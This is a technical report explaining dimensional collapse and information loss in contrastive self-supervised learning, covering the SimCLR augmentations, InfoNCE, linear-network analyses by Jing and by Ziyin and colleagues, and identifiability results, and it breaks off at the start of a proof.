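# Dimensional collapse and information loss in contrastive learning under uneven augmentation

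## Contrastive learning, augmentations and latent factors

Contrastive learning trains a neural network on unlabelled data. The network turns each input, usually an image, into a list of numbers called a vector. Training moves the vectors of two altered copies of the same image closer together and the vectors of different images further apart. Other tasks can then use these vectors. For example, a simple classifier that takes them as input can often learn to tell cats from dogs with few labelled examples.

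The random alterations are called augmentations. As a side effect, properties that they change a lot tend to vanish from the vectors, and some directions of the output space end up almost unused. Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, found empty directions in a standard contrastive model, even though pushing different images apart might be expected to fill every direction.

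### Two views and a loss

*A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced SimCLR, the best-known contrastive method for images. SimCLR makes two views of each image in a batch, each with its own random augmentation. The two views of an image form a positive pair, and the views of all other images in the batch are their negatives. With the default batch of 4,096 images, each view has 8,190 negatives.

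Each view passes through two networks in turn. The first is the backbone, which in most SimCLR experiments is a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network that outputs 2,048 numbers. The second is the projector, a small network with one hidden layer that maps these to 128 numbers, and the loss acts only on those 128. After training, practitioners usually discard the projector and keep the backbone. Researchers are still studying why training with a projector improves the backbone, which *On the Role of the Projector in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (Manna, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) treats as an open question. Chen and colleagues call the backbone the "base encoder", but here "encoder" means the whole mapping that the loss trains, including the projector.

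The loss is InfoNCE, a name that goes back to van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*. In its usual form it reads

$$\mathcal{L}(f)=\mathbb{E}\left[-\ln\frac{e^{f(x)\cdot f(x^+)/\tau}}{e^{f(x)\cdot f(x^+)/\tau}+\sum_{i=1}^{M}e^{f(x)\cdot f(x_i^-)/\tau}}\right]$$

- $x$ is one view, the anchor, and $x^+$ is the other view of the same image.
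- $x_1^-,\dots,x_M^-$ are the $M$ negatives.
- $f$ is the encoder. Its output has length 1, so the product $f(x)\cdot f(x^+)$ is the cosine of the angle between two vectors: 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle, −1 for opposite directions.
- $\tau$, the temperature, is a positive number that sets how much a given difference in similarity counts.
- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over random draws of images and augmentations.

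The fraction is the probability the model assigns to the correct candidate when identifying the other view of $x$ among $M+1$ candidates. InfoNCE is the cross-entropy loss for this classification task. Wang and Isola (2020) point out in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere* that fixing the vectors' length matters because a network could otherwise make these probabilities arbitrarily sharp by lengthening its vectors, without arranging the images any better.

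Suppose the positive has similarity 0.8 to the anchor and three negatives have similarities 0.4, 0 and −0.4. With $\tau=0.5$, the probability on the positive is 0.57 and the loss is about 0.56. Up to a factor $1/\tau$, the gradient pulls the anchor towards the positive with weight $1-0.57=0.43$ and pushes it away from the negatives with weights 0.26, 0.12 and 0.05, which also sum to 0.43. At $\tau=0.1$, the positive's probability rises to 0.98, and the nearest negative accounts for 98% of the push instead of 61%. A low temperature therefore concentrates training on the images hardest to tell apart. Of the four temperatures Chen and colleagues tried, 0.1 worked best.

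With very many negatives the pull and the push separate cleanly. Wang and Isola proved that, as $M$ grows, the loss minus $\ln M$ approaches

$$-\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)\cdot f(x^+)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\ln \mathbb{E}_{x^-}\,e^{f(x)\cdot f(x^-)/\tau}\Big].$$

The pull term, on the left, is smallest exactly when both views of an image always get the same vector, which Wang and Isola call alignment. The push term is smallest when the vectors spread evenly over the unit sphere, which they call uniformity, provided some encoder can achieve that. Encoding a property that differs between the two views, such as colour after a colour change, helps to spread different images out but also drives the two views of one image apart. Whether the property survives training depends on which effect is larger, which in turn depends on the augmentations.

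### The SimCLR recipe

The default SimCLR augmentations run in this order:

1. Crop a random rectangle covering between 8% and 100% of the image's area, with sides in a ratio between 3:4 and 4:3, and resize it to 224 by 224 pixels.
2. Flip the result left to right with probability 0.5.
3. With probability 0.8, jitter the colours: change brightness, contrast and saturation by up to 80%, and shift the hue by up to a fifth of the colour circle in either direction.
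4. With probability 0.2, turn the image to greyscale.
5. With probability 0.5, apply a Gaussian blur with a width between 0.1 and 2 pixels.

Both views go through these steps independently. In 36% of positive pairs, therefore, at least one view has no colour at all.

The strong colour changes are deliberate. Chen and colleagues noticed that different crops of one photograph have nearly the same colour histogram, so a network could match the crops by colour and learn little else. They tested this idea by varying the strength of the colour changes and training a linear probe (a linear classifier on the frozen backbone vectors) to identify the object in ImageNet photographs. Increasing the strength from one eighth of the default to the full default raised the probe's accuracy from 59.6% to 63.2%, and adding blur raised it to 64.5%. The same changes lowered the accuracy of networks trained with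 labels from 77.0% to 75.4%. The recipe was therefore tuned for object recognition, and it helps partly by making colour a poor clue, so some loss of colour information is almost intended.

### Latent factors and the positive conditional

To specify what information a vector retains about an image, theorists describe the image by its latent factors, the properties that generate it. They write the image as $x=g(z)$, where $z$ lists the factors and $g$ turns them into pixels. This report's running example is a photograph of a single object with three factors: shape, hue and sharpness. A sharp photograph of a red mug and a blurry one of a blue jug differ in all three. Real photographs have far more factors than anyone can list, so the best-controlled experiments use synthetic images whose factors the experimenter sets.

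An augmentation acts on pixels, but its effect can be redescribed as a change in the factors. The positive conditional, written $p(z^+\mid z)$, is the probability distribution of the second view's factors $z^+$ given those of the first view, $z$. Starting from the crisp red mug, each augmentation spreads the second view's factors in its own way:

| Augmentation of the second view | Shape | Hue | Sharpness |
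|---|---|---|---|
| Small crop (about 8% of the area) | Large change: perhaps only the handle is left | Little change, if the crop lands on the mug | Some change: enlargement softens the edges |
| Colour jitter or greyscale | Almost none | Large change, or no hue left | Almost none |
| Blur | Little: the outline survives | Little | Large change |

The softening in the top row comes from resizing. To fill the same frame, a crop with 8% of the image's area must be enlarged about 3.5 times more along each side than the full image. Cropping also changes the visible outline drastically, but a handle may still be enough to identify the object as a mug. Rusak, Reizinger and colleagues (2025) assume in *InfoNCE*, a paper named after the loss, that augmentations preserve this kind of class information but change other factors to very different degrees. Augmentation that changes factors by different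 amounts is called uneven, or anisotropic.

Comparing how much augmentation changes different factors requires a common scale, and the natural one is how much each factor varies across the whole dataset. If the photographs contain objects of every colour, shifting the hue by a fifth of the colour circle still leaves a rough hint of the original hue. If they contain only red and orange objects, the same shift is large enough to hide every difference in hue between them.

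Content factors change little within a positive pair, and style factors change a lot. Earlier theory required content to stay exactly fixed and let style vary. Rusak and colleagues use the terms comparatively, which fits the augmentation recipe better because it leaves hardly any factor unchanged. Under colour jitter alone, hue is style and sharpness is content; under blur alone, the reverse is true. Identifiability theorems also depend heavily on the positive conditional. These theorems guarantee, under certain assumptions, that minimising the loss recovers the latent factors up to a simple transformation.

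### Collapse and information loss

Complete collapse means that every input gets the same vector. This trivially minimises a loss that pulls positive pairs together without pushing other vectors apart. Hua, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Decorrelation in Self-Supervised Learning*, produced complete collapse on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, by training only on the distance between two views. With a 128-number output, the standard deviation of the outputs fell to 0.00 and linear probe accuracy was 35.4%. InfoNCE penalises complete collapse because, if all vectors are equal, the model can do no better than guess among the $M+1$ candidates, which gives a loss of $\ln(M+1)$.

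Hua and colleagues then forced each of the 128 outputs to have a standard deviation of 1. The vectors no longer collapsed to a single point, but the outputs now had an average correlation of 0.99. In a version with only two outputs, the vectors lay along a line. This is dimensional collapse, the term Hua and colleagues introduced for vectors that occupy fewer dimensions than their space has. Adding a layer that removed the correlations raised probe accuracy from 70.9% to 84.4%, so in this set-up the collapse was associated with much worse vectors. Collapse is also a matter of degree. Manna and colleagues define it by directions whose variance is below a small threshold because, they argue, variance never reaches exactly zero in practice.

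Information loss means that a latent factor can be recovered only poorly from the vector, or not at all. It differs from dimensional collapse, which concerns how far the vectors spread. Either can occur without the other, although people often infer one from the other.

Suppose an encoder represents shape, hue and sharpness in three of its 128 outputs and leaves the other 125 constant. The collapse is severe, but no information about these factors is lost, because they need only three dimensions. A factor can also remain readable when its direction has very little variance. Dividing the hue output by a thousand reduces its variance by a factor of a million, but a linear readout can undo the change by multiplying by a thousand.

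Trained networks contain features that account for little variance but can still be decoded. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a small network on strings of 32 binary inputs to output an easy feature, the value of one input, and a hard feature, whether the sum of four others is odd. The network got both right every time on new data. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the easy feature accounts for over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer and the hard feature for around 5%. In a plot of the two directions with the most variance, the easy feature forms two clear clusters and the hard one is barely visible.

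Five per cent is faint, but hardly collapsed. In *Unifying Latent Collapse Metrics*, Clapham, Bonheme and Grzes (2026) studied dimensions that standard tests do count as collapsed. They used variational autoencoders, which are networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it. After correcting for scale, they could still decode generating factors and even the class label from some of those dimensions. They summarise the result as "Collapse suppresses amplitude, not content." None of these networks learned contrastively, so the results do not show how often contrastive encoders keep factors in low-variance dimensions. They do show that low variance alone does not establish that information has been lost. However, a direction that is exactly constant carries no information, and rounding, noise or a penalty on large readout weights can make a very faint signal unrecoverable in practice.

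The opposite failure is just as easy to construct. Let a single angle $\theta$, spread evenly over the full circle, describe an object's shape, and let the encoder output

$$f(x)=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\,(\cos\theta,\ \sin\theta,\ \cos2\theta,\ \sin2\theta).$$

These four outputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and the vector always has length 1, so there is no collapse by the usual measures. But the vector contains no information about hue or sharpness, so no readout can recover them. In *LiDAR*, Thilak, Huang and colleagues (2023) object more broadly that a linear map can reshape the spread of the vectors at will, and that even a random mapping can fill many dimensions without being useful.

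### How to measure them

To detect dimensional collapse, Jing and colleagues collect the vectors $v_1,\dots,v_N$ of many images and compute their covariance matrix,

$$C=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}(v_n-\bar v)(v_n-\bar v)^{\top},$$

where $\bar v$ is the average vector. The singular values of $C$, which for a covariance matrix equal its eigenvalues, give the variance along a set of uncorrelated directions. Sorted from largest to smallest they form the spectrum, and values near zero mark collapsed dimensions. The spectrum catches what the variance of single outputs misses. Two outputs with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.99 look healthy one at a time, but their covariance matrix has eigenvalues 1.99 and 0.01.

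Effective rank condenses the spectrum into one number. Divide each eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ by the sum of all of them to get shares $p_i$, and take the exponential of their entropy:

$$r=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big),\qquad p_i=\frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j\lambda_j}.$$

The effective rank is 4 for four equal eigenvalues and 1 when only one eigenvalue is non-zero. For eigenvalues of 1, 1, 0.01 and 0, it is about 2.06 out of 4, while the ordinary rank is 3 because it counts the nearly empty direction in full.

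Papers compute effective rank in different ways. *RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022), which introduced a popular version, uses the singular values of the matrix of vectors itself. For vectors with mean zero, these are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues of $C$, which gives an effective rank of about 2.34 for the same example. *LAYERSCOPE* (2026), a study of video and multimodal models, reports both versions, with different preprocessing for each. Comparing effective ranks across papers therefore requires checking the formula each one uses.

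Garrido and colleagues compared effective rank with accuracy across 110 models and five training methods. Within a given method, a high rank was necessary but not sufficient for good accuracy, and they advise against using rank to compare methods. Thilak and colleagues found that in I-JEPA, which learns by predicting hidden parts of an image, the rank rose sharply early in training and then fell, and accuracy peaked far from the point of highest rank.

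Measuring information loss requires testing whether a factor can be recovered from the learned vectors. Where the true factors are known, Rusak and colleagues fit a linear map from the vectors to the factors and report $R^2$, the share of a factor's variance that the map predicts. A value of 1 means perfect recovery, and 0 means no better than always guessing the factor's average. Lampinen and colleagues ran the regression in the other direction, from the feature to the vectors, and so measured how much of the vectors' variance the feature explains. A feature can explain only 5% of that variance and still be perfectly recoverable, so the direction of the regression matters. A low linear $R^2$ also doesn't prove that a factor is lost, because the vectors may encode it in a non-linear form that a non-linear regression might recover.

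Ordinary photographs have no labels for their true factors, so researchers instead use augmentation readout, in which a linear classifier predicts from frozen vectors which augmentation an image received. For a balanced two-way choice, such as greyscale or not, guessing gives 50%, and a score near 50% suggests that the vectors contain little information about the change. The guessing level depends on the design of the test. Chen and colleagues give it as 80% for colour against greyscale and 25% for a choice among four rotations.

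Readout is only a proxy for how well an encoder represents the factor. An encoder can score highly at detecting greyscale images by encoding only whether colour is present, even if it doesn't distinguish a red mug from a blue one.

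## A linear network: when augmentation noise empties a dimension

Jing and colleagues studied an encoder made of a single matrix because its training can be described by a formula, unlike that of a ResNet-50. They found that strong augmentation noise can empty some of the encoder's output directions. They also found a cause of dimensional collapse that doesn't require strong augmentation but only appears in networks with at least two layers. Ziyin, Lubana and colleagues dispute the single-matrix result in *What Shapes the Loss Landscape of Self Supervised Learning?* (2022). They calculate that plain InfoNCE never completely empties a dimension of a linear network, however strong the noise. Much of the disagreement comes from whether the negatives also carry augmentation noise.

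### One matrix and additive noise

The input $x$ is a list of numbers, and the encoder multiplies it by a weight matrix, so $z=Wx$. Augmentation adds random noise, which makes the second view $x'=x+\varepsilon$. Each coordinate of $x$ can stand for a latent factor. If the first coordinate is shape and the second is hue, colour jitter amounts to noise on the second coordinate. The loss is InfoNCE with squared distances in place of cosines:

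$$\mathcal L=-\sum_i\ln\frac{e^{-|z_i-z_i'|^2/2}}{e^{-|z_i-z_i'|^2/2}+\sum_{j\ne i}e^{-|z_i-z_j|^2/2}}$$

For outputs of length 1, this agrees with the cosine version at a temperature of 1, but the linear model does not fix the length of its outputs.

Training follows the gradient in infinitely small steps, an idealisation known as gradient flow. Let $\alpha_{ij}$ be the probability that the model assigns to negative $j$ when it looks for the partner of $x_i$, and $\alpha_{ii}$ the probability it assigns to the true partner. As in the cosine version, the positive pulls with weight $1-\alpha_{ii}$ and the negatives push with weights $\alpha_{ij}$. Every distance in the loss has the form $|W(x-y)|^2/2$, whose gradient with respect to $W$ is $W(x-y)(x-y)^\top$. All the pushes and pulls therefore collect into one matrix $X$:

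$$\frac{dW}{dt}=WX,\qquad X=\sum_i\sum_{j\neq i}\alpha_{ij}(x_i-x_j)(x_i-x_j)^\top-\sum_i(1-\alpha_{ii})(x_i'-x_i)(x_i'-x_i)^\top$$

The first sum is a weighted covariance of the data and measures how far apart different inputs lie in each direction. The second is a weighted covariance of the augmentation and measures how far apart two views of one input lie. $X$ is positive in directions where the data vary more than the augmentation, which makes the weights grow, and negative in directions where the augmentation varies more, which makes them shrink.

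If $X$ stays constant, the solution is $W(t)=W(0)\,e^{Xt}$, so the encoder's response along an eigenvector of $X$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$ is multiplied by $e^{\lambda t}$. Suppose shape and hue each have a weighted data variance of 0.5, and colour jitter adds noise with a weighted variance of 1 to hue alone. Then $X=\mathrm{diag}(0.5,-0.5)$. By $t=6$, the response to shape has been multiplied by $e^{3}\approx20$ and the response to hue by $e^{-3}\approx0.05$. An encoder that started equally sensitive to both is then about 400 times more sensitive to shape than to hue. Jing and colleagues state as a theorem that $W$ has vanishing singular values when $X$ is fixed and has negative eigenvalues. The covariance matrix of the outputs then loses rank as well.

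At any finite time the output still contains the hue if $W(0)$ is invertible, because $e^{Xt}$ always is. How well a linear readout recovers it depends on the readout's penalty on large weights, as in ridge regression. If the penalty is 0.001 times the squared weight, and the encoder has scaled a factor with variance 1 by $w$, the readout fails to predict a share $\left(0.001/(w^2+0.001)\right)^2$ of the factor's variance. As collapse shrinks $w$, this share rises gradually, from 8% at $w=0.05$ to 83% at $w=0.01$, which the example above reaches at about $t=9$.

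Jing and colleagues checked the prediction numerically with a 16 × 16 weight matrix and data that varied equally in all 16 directions. They added Gaussian noise of adjustable strength to a block of eight coordinates and left the other eight unchanged. When the noise was strong, some of the matrix's singular values vanished, as predicted.

### Two layers and weak augmentation

If the noise is weaker than the data variance in every direction, all eigenvalues of $X$ are positive and every direction of the one-layer network grows. With a second layer, so that $z=W_2W_1x$, some directions can still grow much more slowly than others.

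The singular value decomposition writes each weight matrix as a rotation, a stretch along perpendicular directions and another rotation. The singular values are the amounts of stretch. Jing and colleagues prove that the two layers line up during training: the directions that the first layer stretches on its output side come to match the directions that the second layer stretches on its input side. The proof requires $X$ to remain positive definite, the product $W_2W_1$ never to reach zero, and the final singular values to differ from one another. Once the layers have lined up, the network splits into separate channels. Each channel has one stretch $\sigma_1$ from the first layer and one stretch $\sigma_2$ from the second, which change according to

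$$\frac{d\sigma_1}{dt}=\lambda\,\sigma_1\sigma_2^2,\qquad \frac{d\sigma_2}{dt}=\lambda\,\sigma_2\sigma_1^2,$$

where $\lambda$ is the value of $X$ along the channel's input direction. Each stretch grows in proportion to itself and to the square of its partner, so a channel that starts small grows slowly in both layers.

If the two stretches of a channel start equal and $\lambda$ stays at 0.5, the channel's total gain $p=\sigma_1\sigma_2$ is $p(t)=p(0)/(1-p(0)\,t)$. By $t=0.9$, a channel with an initial gain of 1 has grown to 10, while one that started at 0.01 has grown to 0.0101. The ratio between them has risen from 100 to about 990. In a one-layer network, both would have grown by 57% and the ratio would have stayed at 100.

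Uneven augmentation still matters here when it is too weak to make $X$ negative. If shape and hue both start with a gain of 1, and milder jitter reduces $\lambda$ for hue to 0.25, then at $t=0.9$ the gain is 10 for shape and 1.8 for hue. With one layer, the same $\lambda$ values would give gains of 1.57 and 1.25.

Meta AI's *Understanding and mitigating dimensional collapse in contrastive learning methods* (2022), a plain-language account by two of the paper's authors, notes that this mechanism requires the opposite condition on $X$ from collapse by strong augmentation. The mechanism also produces a weaker collapse, in which nothing drives the small channels towards zero. They stay small because the model soon identifies most positives with near certainty, which reduces all the weights $\alpha_{ij}$ and slows all growth before the small channels can catch up. Longer training or a different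 starting point could therefore change which channels stay small.

### Whether the noise cancels

Ziyin and colleagues analyse the same loss and kind of linear network, but they add noise to every view, including the negatives. SimCLR does this too, since its negatives are augmented views of other images. They treat the loss as a function of $W$ and examine its shape near $W=0$, where all outputs coincide, rather than following the weights through time. If the loss rises as the weights move away from zero in some direction, small weights in that direction shrink back and the direction empties. The direction fills if the loss falls instead.

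Let $a$ be the variance of the data along one direction and $c$ the variance of the noise in a single view. Two views of the same input differ by two independent draws of noise, so their difference has variance $2c$. Views of two different inputs also differ in the data, so their difference has variance $2a+2c$. Near $W=0$, all candidates have nearly the same embedding, so the softmax weights are effectively equal and the noise in the push cancels the noise in the pull. This leaves $2a$, which is positive in any direction where the data vary.

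Jing and colleagues, by contrast, write noise only into the difference between $x_i$ and its partner $x_i'$, and leave the negatives clean. The two set-ups give different signs for the same amounts of data and noise:

| Inputs with noise | Variance behind the push | Variance behind the pull | $X$ near $W=0$ | With $a=1$, $c=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the positive | $2a$ | $c$ | $2a-c$ | −1 |
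| Every view | $2a+2c$ | $2c$ | $2a$ | 2 |

The values of $X$ here are averages per unit of softmax weight. With clean negatives, the direction collapses when the noise exceeds twice the data variance, but with noisy negatives it does not collapse at any noise level.

The assumption that $X$ stays fixed can matter as well. For Gaussian data and noise and an unlimited supply of negatives, one can compute $X$ exactly along a single direction with weight $w$:

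$$X_{\text{clean}}=a(q+q^2)-c,\quad q=\frac{1}{1+aw^2};\qquad X_{\text{noisy}}=(a+c)(q+q^2)-2c,\quad q=\frac{1}{1+(a+c)w^2}$$

In both cases $q$ falls from 1 towards 0 as $w$ grows, so $X$ is largest at $w=0$. With clean negatives and $c>2a$, this largest value is negative, so $X$ is negative for every $w$. The weight then shrinks to zero whether $X$ is held fixed or allowed to change with $w$. With weaker noise, or with noisy negatives, holding $X$ fixed can predict a collapse that does not happen.

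With noisy negatives and $a=c=1$, $X$ is 2 at $w=0$, crosses zero at $w\approx0.56$ and approaches −2 for large weights. At $w=1$, $X\approx-1.1$. If $X$ is frozen at that value, the weight decays exponentially from 1 to zero and the direction appears to collapse. If $X$ changes with the weight, the decay slows and stops at 0.56. With clean negatives and the same $a$ and $c$, $X$ is −0.25 at $w=1$, which would also empty the direction if it stayed fixed, but the weight stops at about 0.79. The theorem of Jing and colleagues is therefore correct for a fixed $X$, but in a model that augments every view the eigenvalue does not stay negative.

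Ziyin and colleagues prove a more general version for Gaussian data and noise, using an approximation to the loss near $W=0$. They show that every local minimum for plain InfoNCE has the highest rank that the data and the network's dimensions allow. Solutions that leave directions empty unnecessarily are saddle points, where the gradient is zero but the loss decreases in at least one direction.

Their "no collapse" means that no direction becomes exactly empty, and a direction can still become very faint. When the noise covariance shares its directions with the data covariance, the approximation puts the minimum at

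$$w^2=\frac{a}{2(a+c)^2}.$$

For $a=1$, raising the noise variance from 9 to 19 reduces $w^2$ from 0.005 to 0.00125. Ziyin and colleagues tested this with 32-dimensional Gaussian data and 5,000 training steps. The smallest singular values of $W^\top W$ followed the predicted scaling and did not vanish at any noise strength. Under the formula, they fall as $\sigma^{-4}$ for strong noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ (the paper's appendix omits the minus sign in the exponent).

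A definition of collapse with a small variance cutoff, such as the one Manna and colleagues adopt, would count many of these faint directions as collapsed. Under strong noise, the two analyses can predict similar-looking spectra. They differ over whether variance disappears once the noise passes a sharp threshold or fades gradually as the noise grows.

Small changes to the loss bring back exact collapse. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, collapses every direction whose data variance is below the penalty's strength, with or without augmentation. If the positive's term in the denominator is instead multiplied by a factor $\alpha$ below 1, a direction collapses when $(1-\alpha)c/N\geq a$, where $N$ is the number of training examples. Even with $\alpha=0.1$ and noise of 25 times the data variance, that requires fewer than 23 examples. Ziyin and colleagues say that $\alpha=0$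 gives SimCLR's loss, but SimCLR's published formula keeps the positive's term at full weight ($\alpha=1$).

### Outputs of fixed length

SimCLR rescales every output to length 1. A linear network cannot give all its outputs the same length, so Ziyin and colleagues require only an average squared length of 1. This fixes the encoder's total variance, so increasing the variance in one direction leaves less for the others.

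For direction $i$, let $r_i=a_i/(a_i+c_i)$ be the share of the variance among views that comes from the data and not from the noise. In their approximation the direction keeps some variance only if

$$r_i+\frac{2}{d}>\bar r,$$

where $d$ is the number of directions in use and $\bar r$ is the average share across them. The comparison is now with the other directions. Suppose there are ten directions and augmentation leaves nine of them untouched, so their share is 1. The tenth survives only if its own share exceeds 0.78, which means that its noise variance must stay below about 29% of its data variance. Without the fixed length, the same loss would have kept this direction at any noise level.

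If noise reduces every direction's share by the same amount, every share equals the average and the condition always holds. Strong augmentation therefore causes collapse in this model only when it is uneven. Ziyin and colleagues give an example in which one direction has no noise and all the others have noise as large as their data variance. No direction collapses, because almost all are equally noisy. But if sufficiently strong noise is concentrated on one direction of several, that direction always collapses.

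Unevenness here is relative to the data's variance, so noise of equal strength in every direction can still be uneven. Ziyin and colleagues added the same noise to all 32 directions in their simulation with normalised outputs, but the training sample happened to vary less in some directions than in others. The directions with the smallest variances, roughly 0.2, collapsed at noise variances well below that.

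The condition also depends on the temperature. Dividing cosines by $\tau$ affects the loss in the same way as giving the outputs squared length $1/\tau$, so the margin changes from $2/d$ to $2/(\tau d)$. With 128 directions, the margin is 0.016 at $\tau=1$ and 0.16 at $\tau=0.1$. A low temperature should therefore prevent collapse in directions with somewhat more noise than average, at least within the linear approximation.

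Adding a constant offset to the output makes the problem worse. The offset alone can give the output its required length, so the weights no longer have to. Ziyin and colleagues show that even complete collapse then becomes possible.

### When an empty direction helps

Whether an empty direction does any harm depends on what a later task needs. To study this, Ziyin and colleagues wanted a loss that collapses on demand, and they obtained one by multiplying the push term by a number $\beta$. They call it β-InfoNCE:

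$$\mathbb E_x\left[\tfrac12|f(x)-f(x')|^2+\beta\ln\mathbb E_{\chi}\,e^{-|f(x)-f(\chi)|^2/2}\right]$$

Here $\chi$ is a view of another input. At $\beta=1$ the noise in the push cancels the noise in the pull. Below 1 the cancellation is incomplete, and a direction collapses when $(1-\beta)c\geq\beta a$. (The paper's printed expansion omits the factor $\beta$ in front of the data term.) At $\beta=\tfrac12$ the direction collapses once the noise is as strong as the data's own variation ($c=a$).

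The test problem has two input features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the target is a multiple of $x_1$ alone. So $x_1$ is the content the task needs, and $x_2$ is style. The augmentation adds noise with total variance $\sigma^2$, with a share $\theta$ on $x_2$ and the rest on $x_1$. Ziyin and colleagues trained a linear encoder with β-InfoNCE at $\beta=\tfrac12$, then fitted a ridge regression from its outputs to the target, using the same penalty of 0.001 as in the earlier example.

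When all the noise fell on the irrelevant feature, prediction error dropped as that feature's direction collapsed, but when the noise fell equally on both features, error rose as directions collapsed. The changes were abrupt and occurred near the noise levels at which the theory predicts collapse. If both features have variance 1, noise on $x_2$ alone collapses that direction once $\sigma^2$ reaches 1 and leaves $x_1$ intact. Equal noise collapses both directions once $\sigma^2$ reaches 2, leaving the regression no information to predict from.

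A regression with enough labelled examples could learn to ignore $x_2$ on its own, so removing the feature in advance should help most when labels are scarce. This benefit also relies on the augmentation's designer knowing which feature the task will need. An encoder trained with noise on $x_2$ would work badly for predicting $x_2$, just as one trained to discard hue would for telling a red mug from a blue one. Ziyin and colleagues therefore describe dimensional collapse as neutral in itself.

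### Large learning rates

All these results concern gradient flow or the minima of the loss, but real training takes steps of finite size. Li, Nguyen and Pimentel-Alarcón (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Orthonormal Prototypes*, argue that overly large steps can cause collapse by themselves.

Li and colleagues first prove that InfoNCE with normalised outputs has zero gradient whenever all the vectors lie on one line. On a line, every push or pull on a vector points along the vector itself, so it could only change the vector's length, and normalisation cancels that change. Training that lands exactly on such a configuration therefore has no gradient to move it away. They call these configurations local optima, but a zero gradient doesn't establish that. Fully collapsed outputs give a high loss, and in the unnormalised linear model of Ziyin and colleagues the corresponding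 points are not minima.

To test whether training can reach this state, Li and colleagues placed 50 random points in a 50-dimensional space, with the two views of each input already at the same point, and ran gradient descent on InfoNCE at a temperature of 0.1. The points spread out more evenly across the dimensions at learning rates of 0.01 and 0.1, but collapsed onto a single line at a learning rate of 1. They attribute the collapse to overshoot in the push from the negatives. In their account, each large step shifts the average of all the vectors, the gradients begin to point in similar directions, and further steps amplify the shift.

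The paper also derives a best learning rate of half the temperature, but the derivation rests on a faulty bound, so the simulation is better evidence. At a learning rate of zero, the bound should leave the average vector unchanged because nothing moves, but in general it doesn't.

Li and colleagues trained a wide ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet at learning rates from 0.1 to 10. Two baseline losses failed at a rate of 10. Adding a loss term that pulls images towards perpendicular class vectors reduced the damage, but this term needs labels. They report classification accuracy for these runs but not the spectrum, so ordinary instability at a very high learning rate could explain part of the failure.

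This mechanism does not involve augmentation, since the two views in the simulation are identical from the start. It can explain why a badly tuned run collapses, but not why hue would vanish while shape survives. Ziyin and colleagues had already acknowledged that their account does not cover training dynamics. Large learning rates and small batches can sometimes make training settle at saddle points, which in their model are the collapsed solutions.

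### From linear to deep networks

In the first version of their paper, Ziyin and colleagues explain that non-linearity is not necessary for a phenomenon that appears in a linear network, but must play a part if the phenomenon never appears there. Neither inference shows that deep and linear networks collapse for the same reason.

The main obstacle is that the linear model treats each latent factor as a direction in the input, but hue, shape and sharpness are not directions in pixel space. A deep network computes its own features from the pixels, and how much augmentation disturbs those features depends on what the network has learned. Jing and colleagues accept this limit, writing that what counts as strong augmentation in a non-linear network depends on finer statistical properties of the noise and on the network's capacity. They found a similar collapse under weak augmentation in networks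 with more layers and in networks with ReLU non-linearities between layers, but these were still toy networks.

Ziyin and colleagues argue that the loss landscape near zero should look much the same in deep networks. They write the encoder as a last linear layer $W$ applied to features $\phi(x)$ from the layers below. Rotating all the outputs together preserves the distances and angles between them, so the loss doesn't change. An expansion of the loss in $W$ can therefore contain only even powers, and for given features the second-order term determines whether small weights grow or shrink. The analysis of the last layer has the same form as before, with feature covariances in place of input covariances. But the feature covariances change throughout training, and the theory doesn't predict how.

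They compared the linear theory with a ResNet-18 trained by SimCLR on CIFAR-10. After training, they split the singular values of the last layer into a larger and a smaller half, rescaled each half separately and mapped how the loss changed. As augmentation became stronger, the map changed as the theory predicts, from no collapse to dimensional collapse to complete collapse. A vision transformer, which has a quite different architecture, gave similar results. The maps cover only rescalings of the last layer in trained networks, so they don't show how training reaches a collapsed solution.

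Manna and colleagues study full convolutional networks and also trace most of the loss of rank to the last layer, whose output enters the loss function. They regard the earlier study of causes by Jing and colleagues as limited to toy examples. They model only the final two convolutional layers and the projector as linear, and treat everything before them as given. Regularising the weights of the last layer alone raised SimCLR's accuracy by more than one percentage point on ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The networks in the experiments kept all their non-linearities, so the result supports treating the last layers as linear, but it doesn't test whether augmentation noise causes the loss of rank there.

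Measurements on trained networks broadly agree with the linear theory. SimCLR on ImageNet leaves about 30 output dimensions nearly empty, according to Meta AI, and *Toward a Geometrical Understanding of Self-supervised Contrastive Learning* (2022) links stronger augmentation to a lower rank in the projector's weights. Neither finding shows which factors disappeared. Identifying them requires data with known factors and a theory of how the positive conditional treats each one.

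## Factors on a sphere that vary by different amounts

Identifiability theory drops the linear model's assumption that each latent factor is a direction in the input. The generator $g$, which turns factors into inputs, may be nonlinear as long as it preserves all information about the factors, and the encoder may be any sufficiently flexible function. In *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021) proved that an encoder that minimises InfoNCE recovers the factors, up to a rotation or reflection, if all factors vary equally within a positive pair. If some factors vary more than others, an encoder that minimises the same loss can discard the more variable ones entirely.

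### Equal variation

Zimmermann and colleagues place the factors on a unit sphere, so that the list $z$ has length 1, like the encoder's normalised output. Every point on the sphere is equally common in the data. The positive conditional is the von Mises–Fisher distribution, a counterpart of the Gaussian for spheres:

$$p(z^+\mid z)\propto e^{\kappa\, z\cdot z^+}$$

The concentration $\kappa$ sets how close the second view stays to the first. The density of the second view depends only on its angle to the first, so no factor varies more than another.

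The proof has three steps, in which $h=f\circ g$ is the map from the true factors to the encoder's output.

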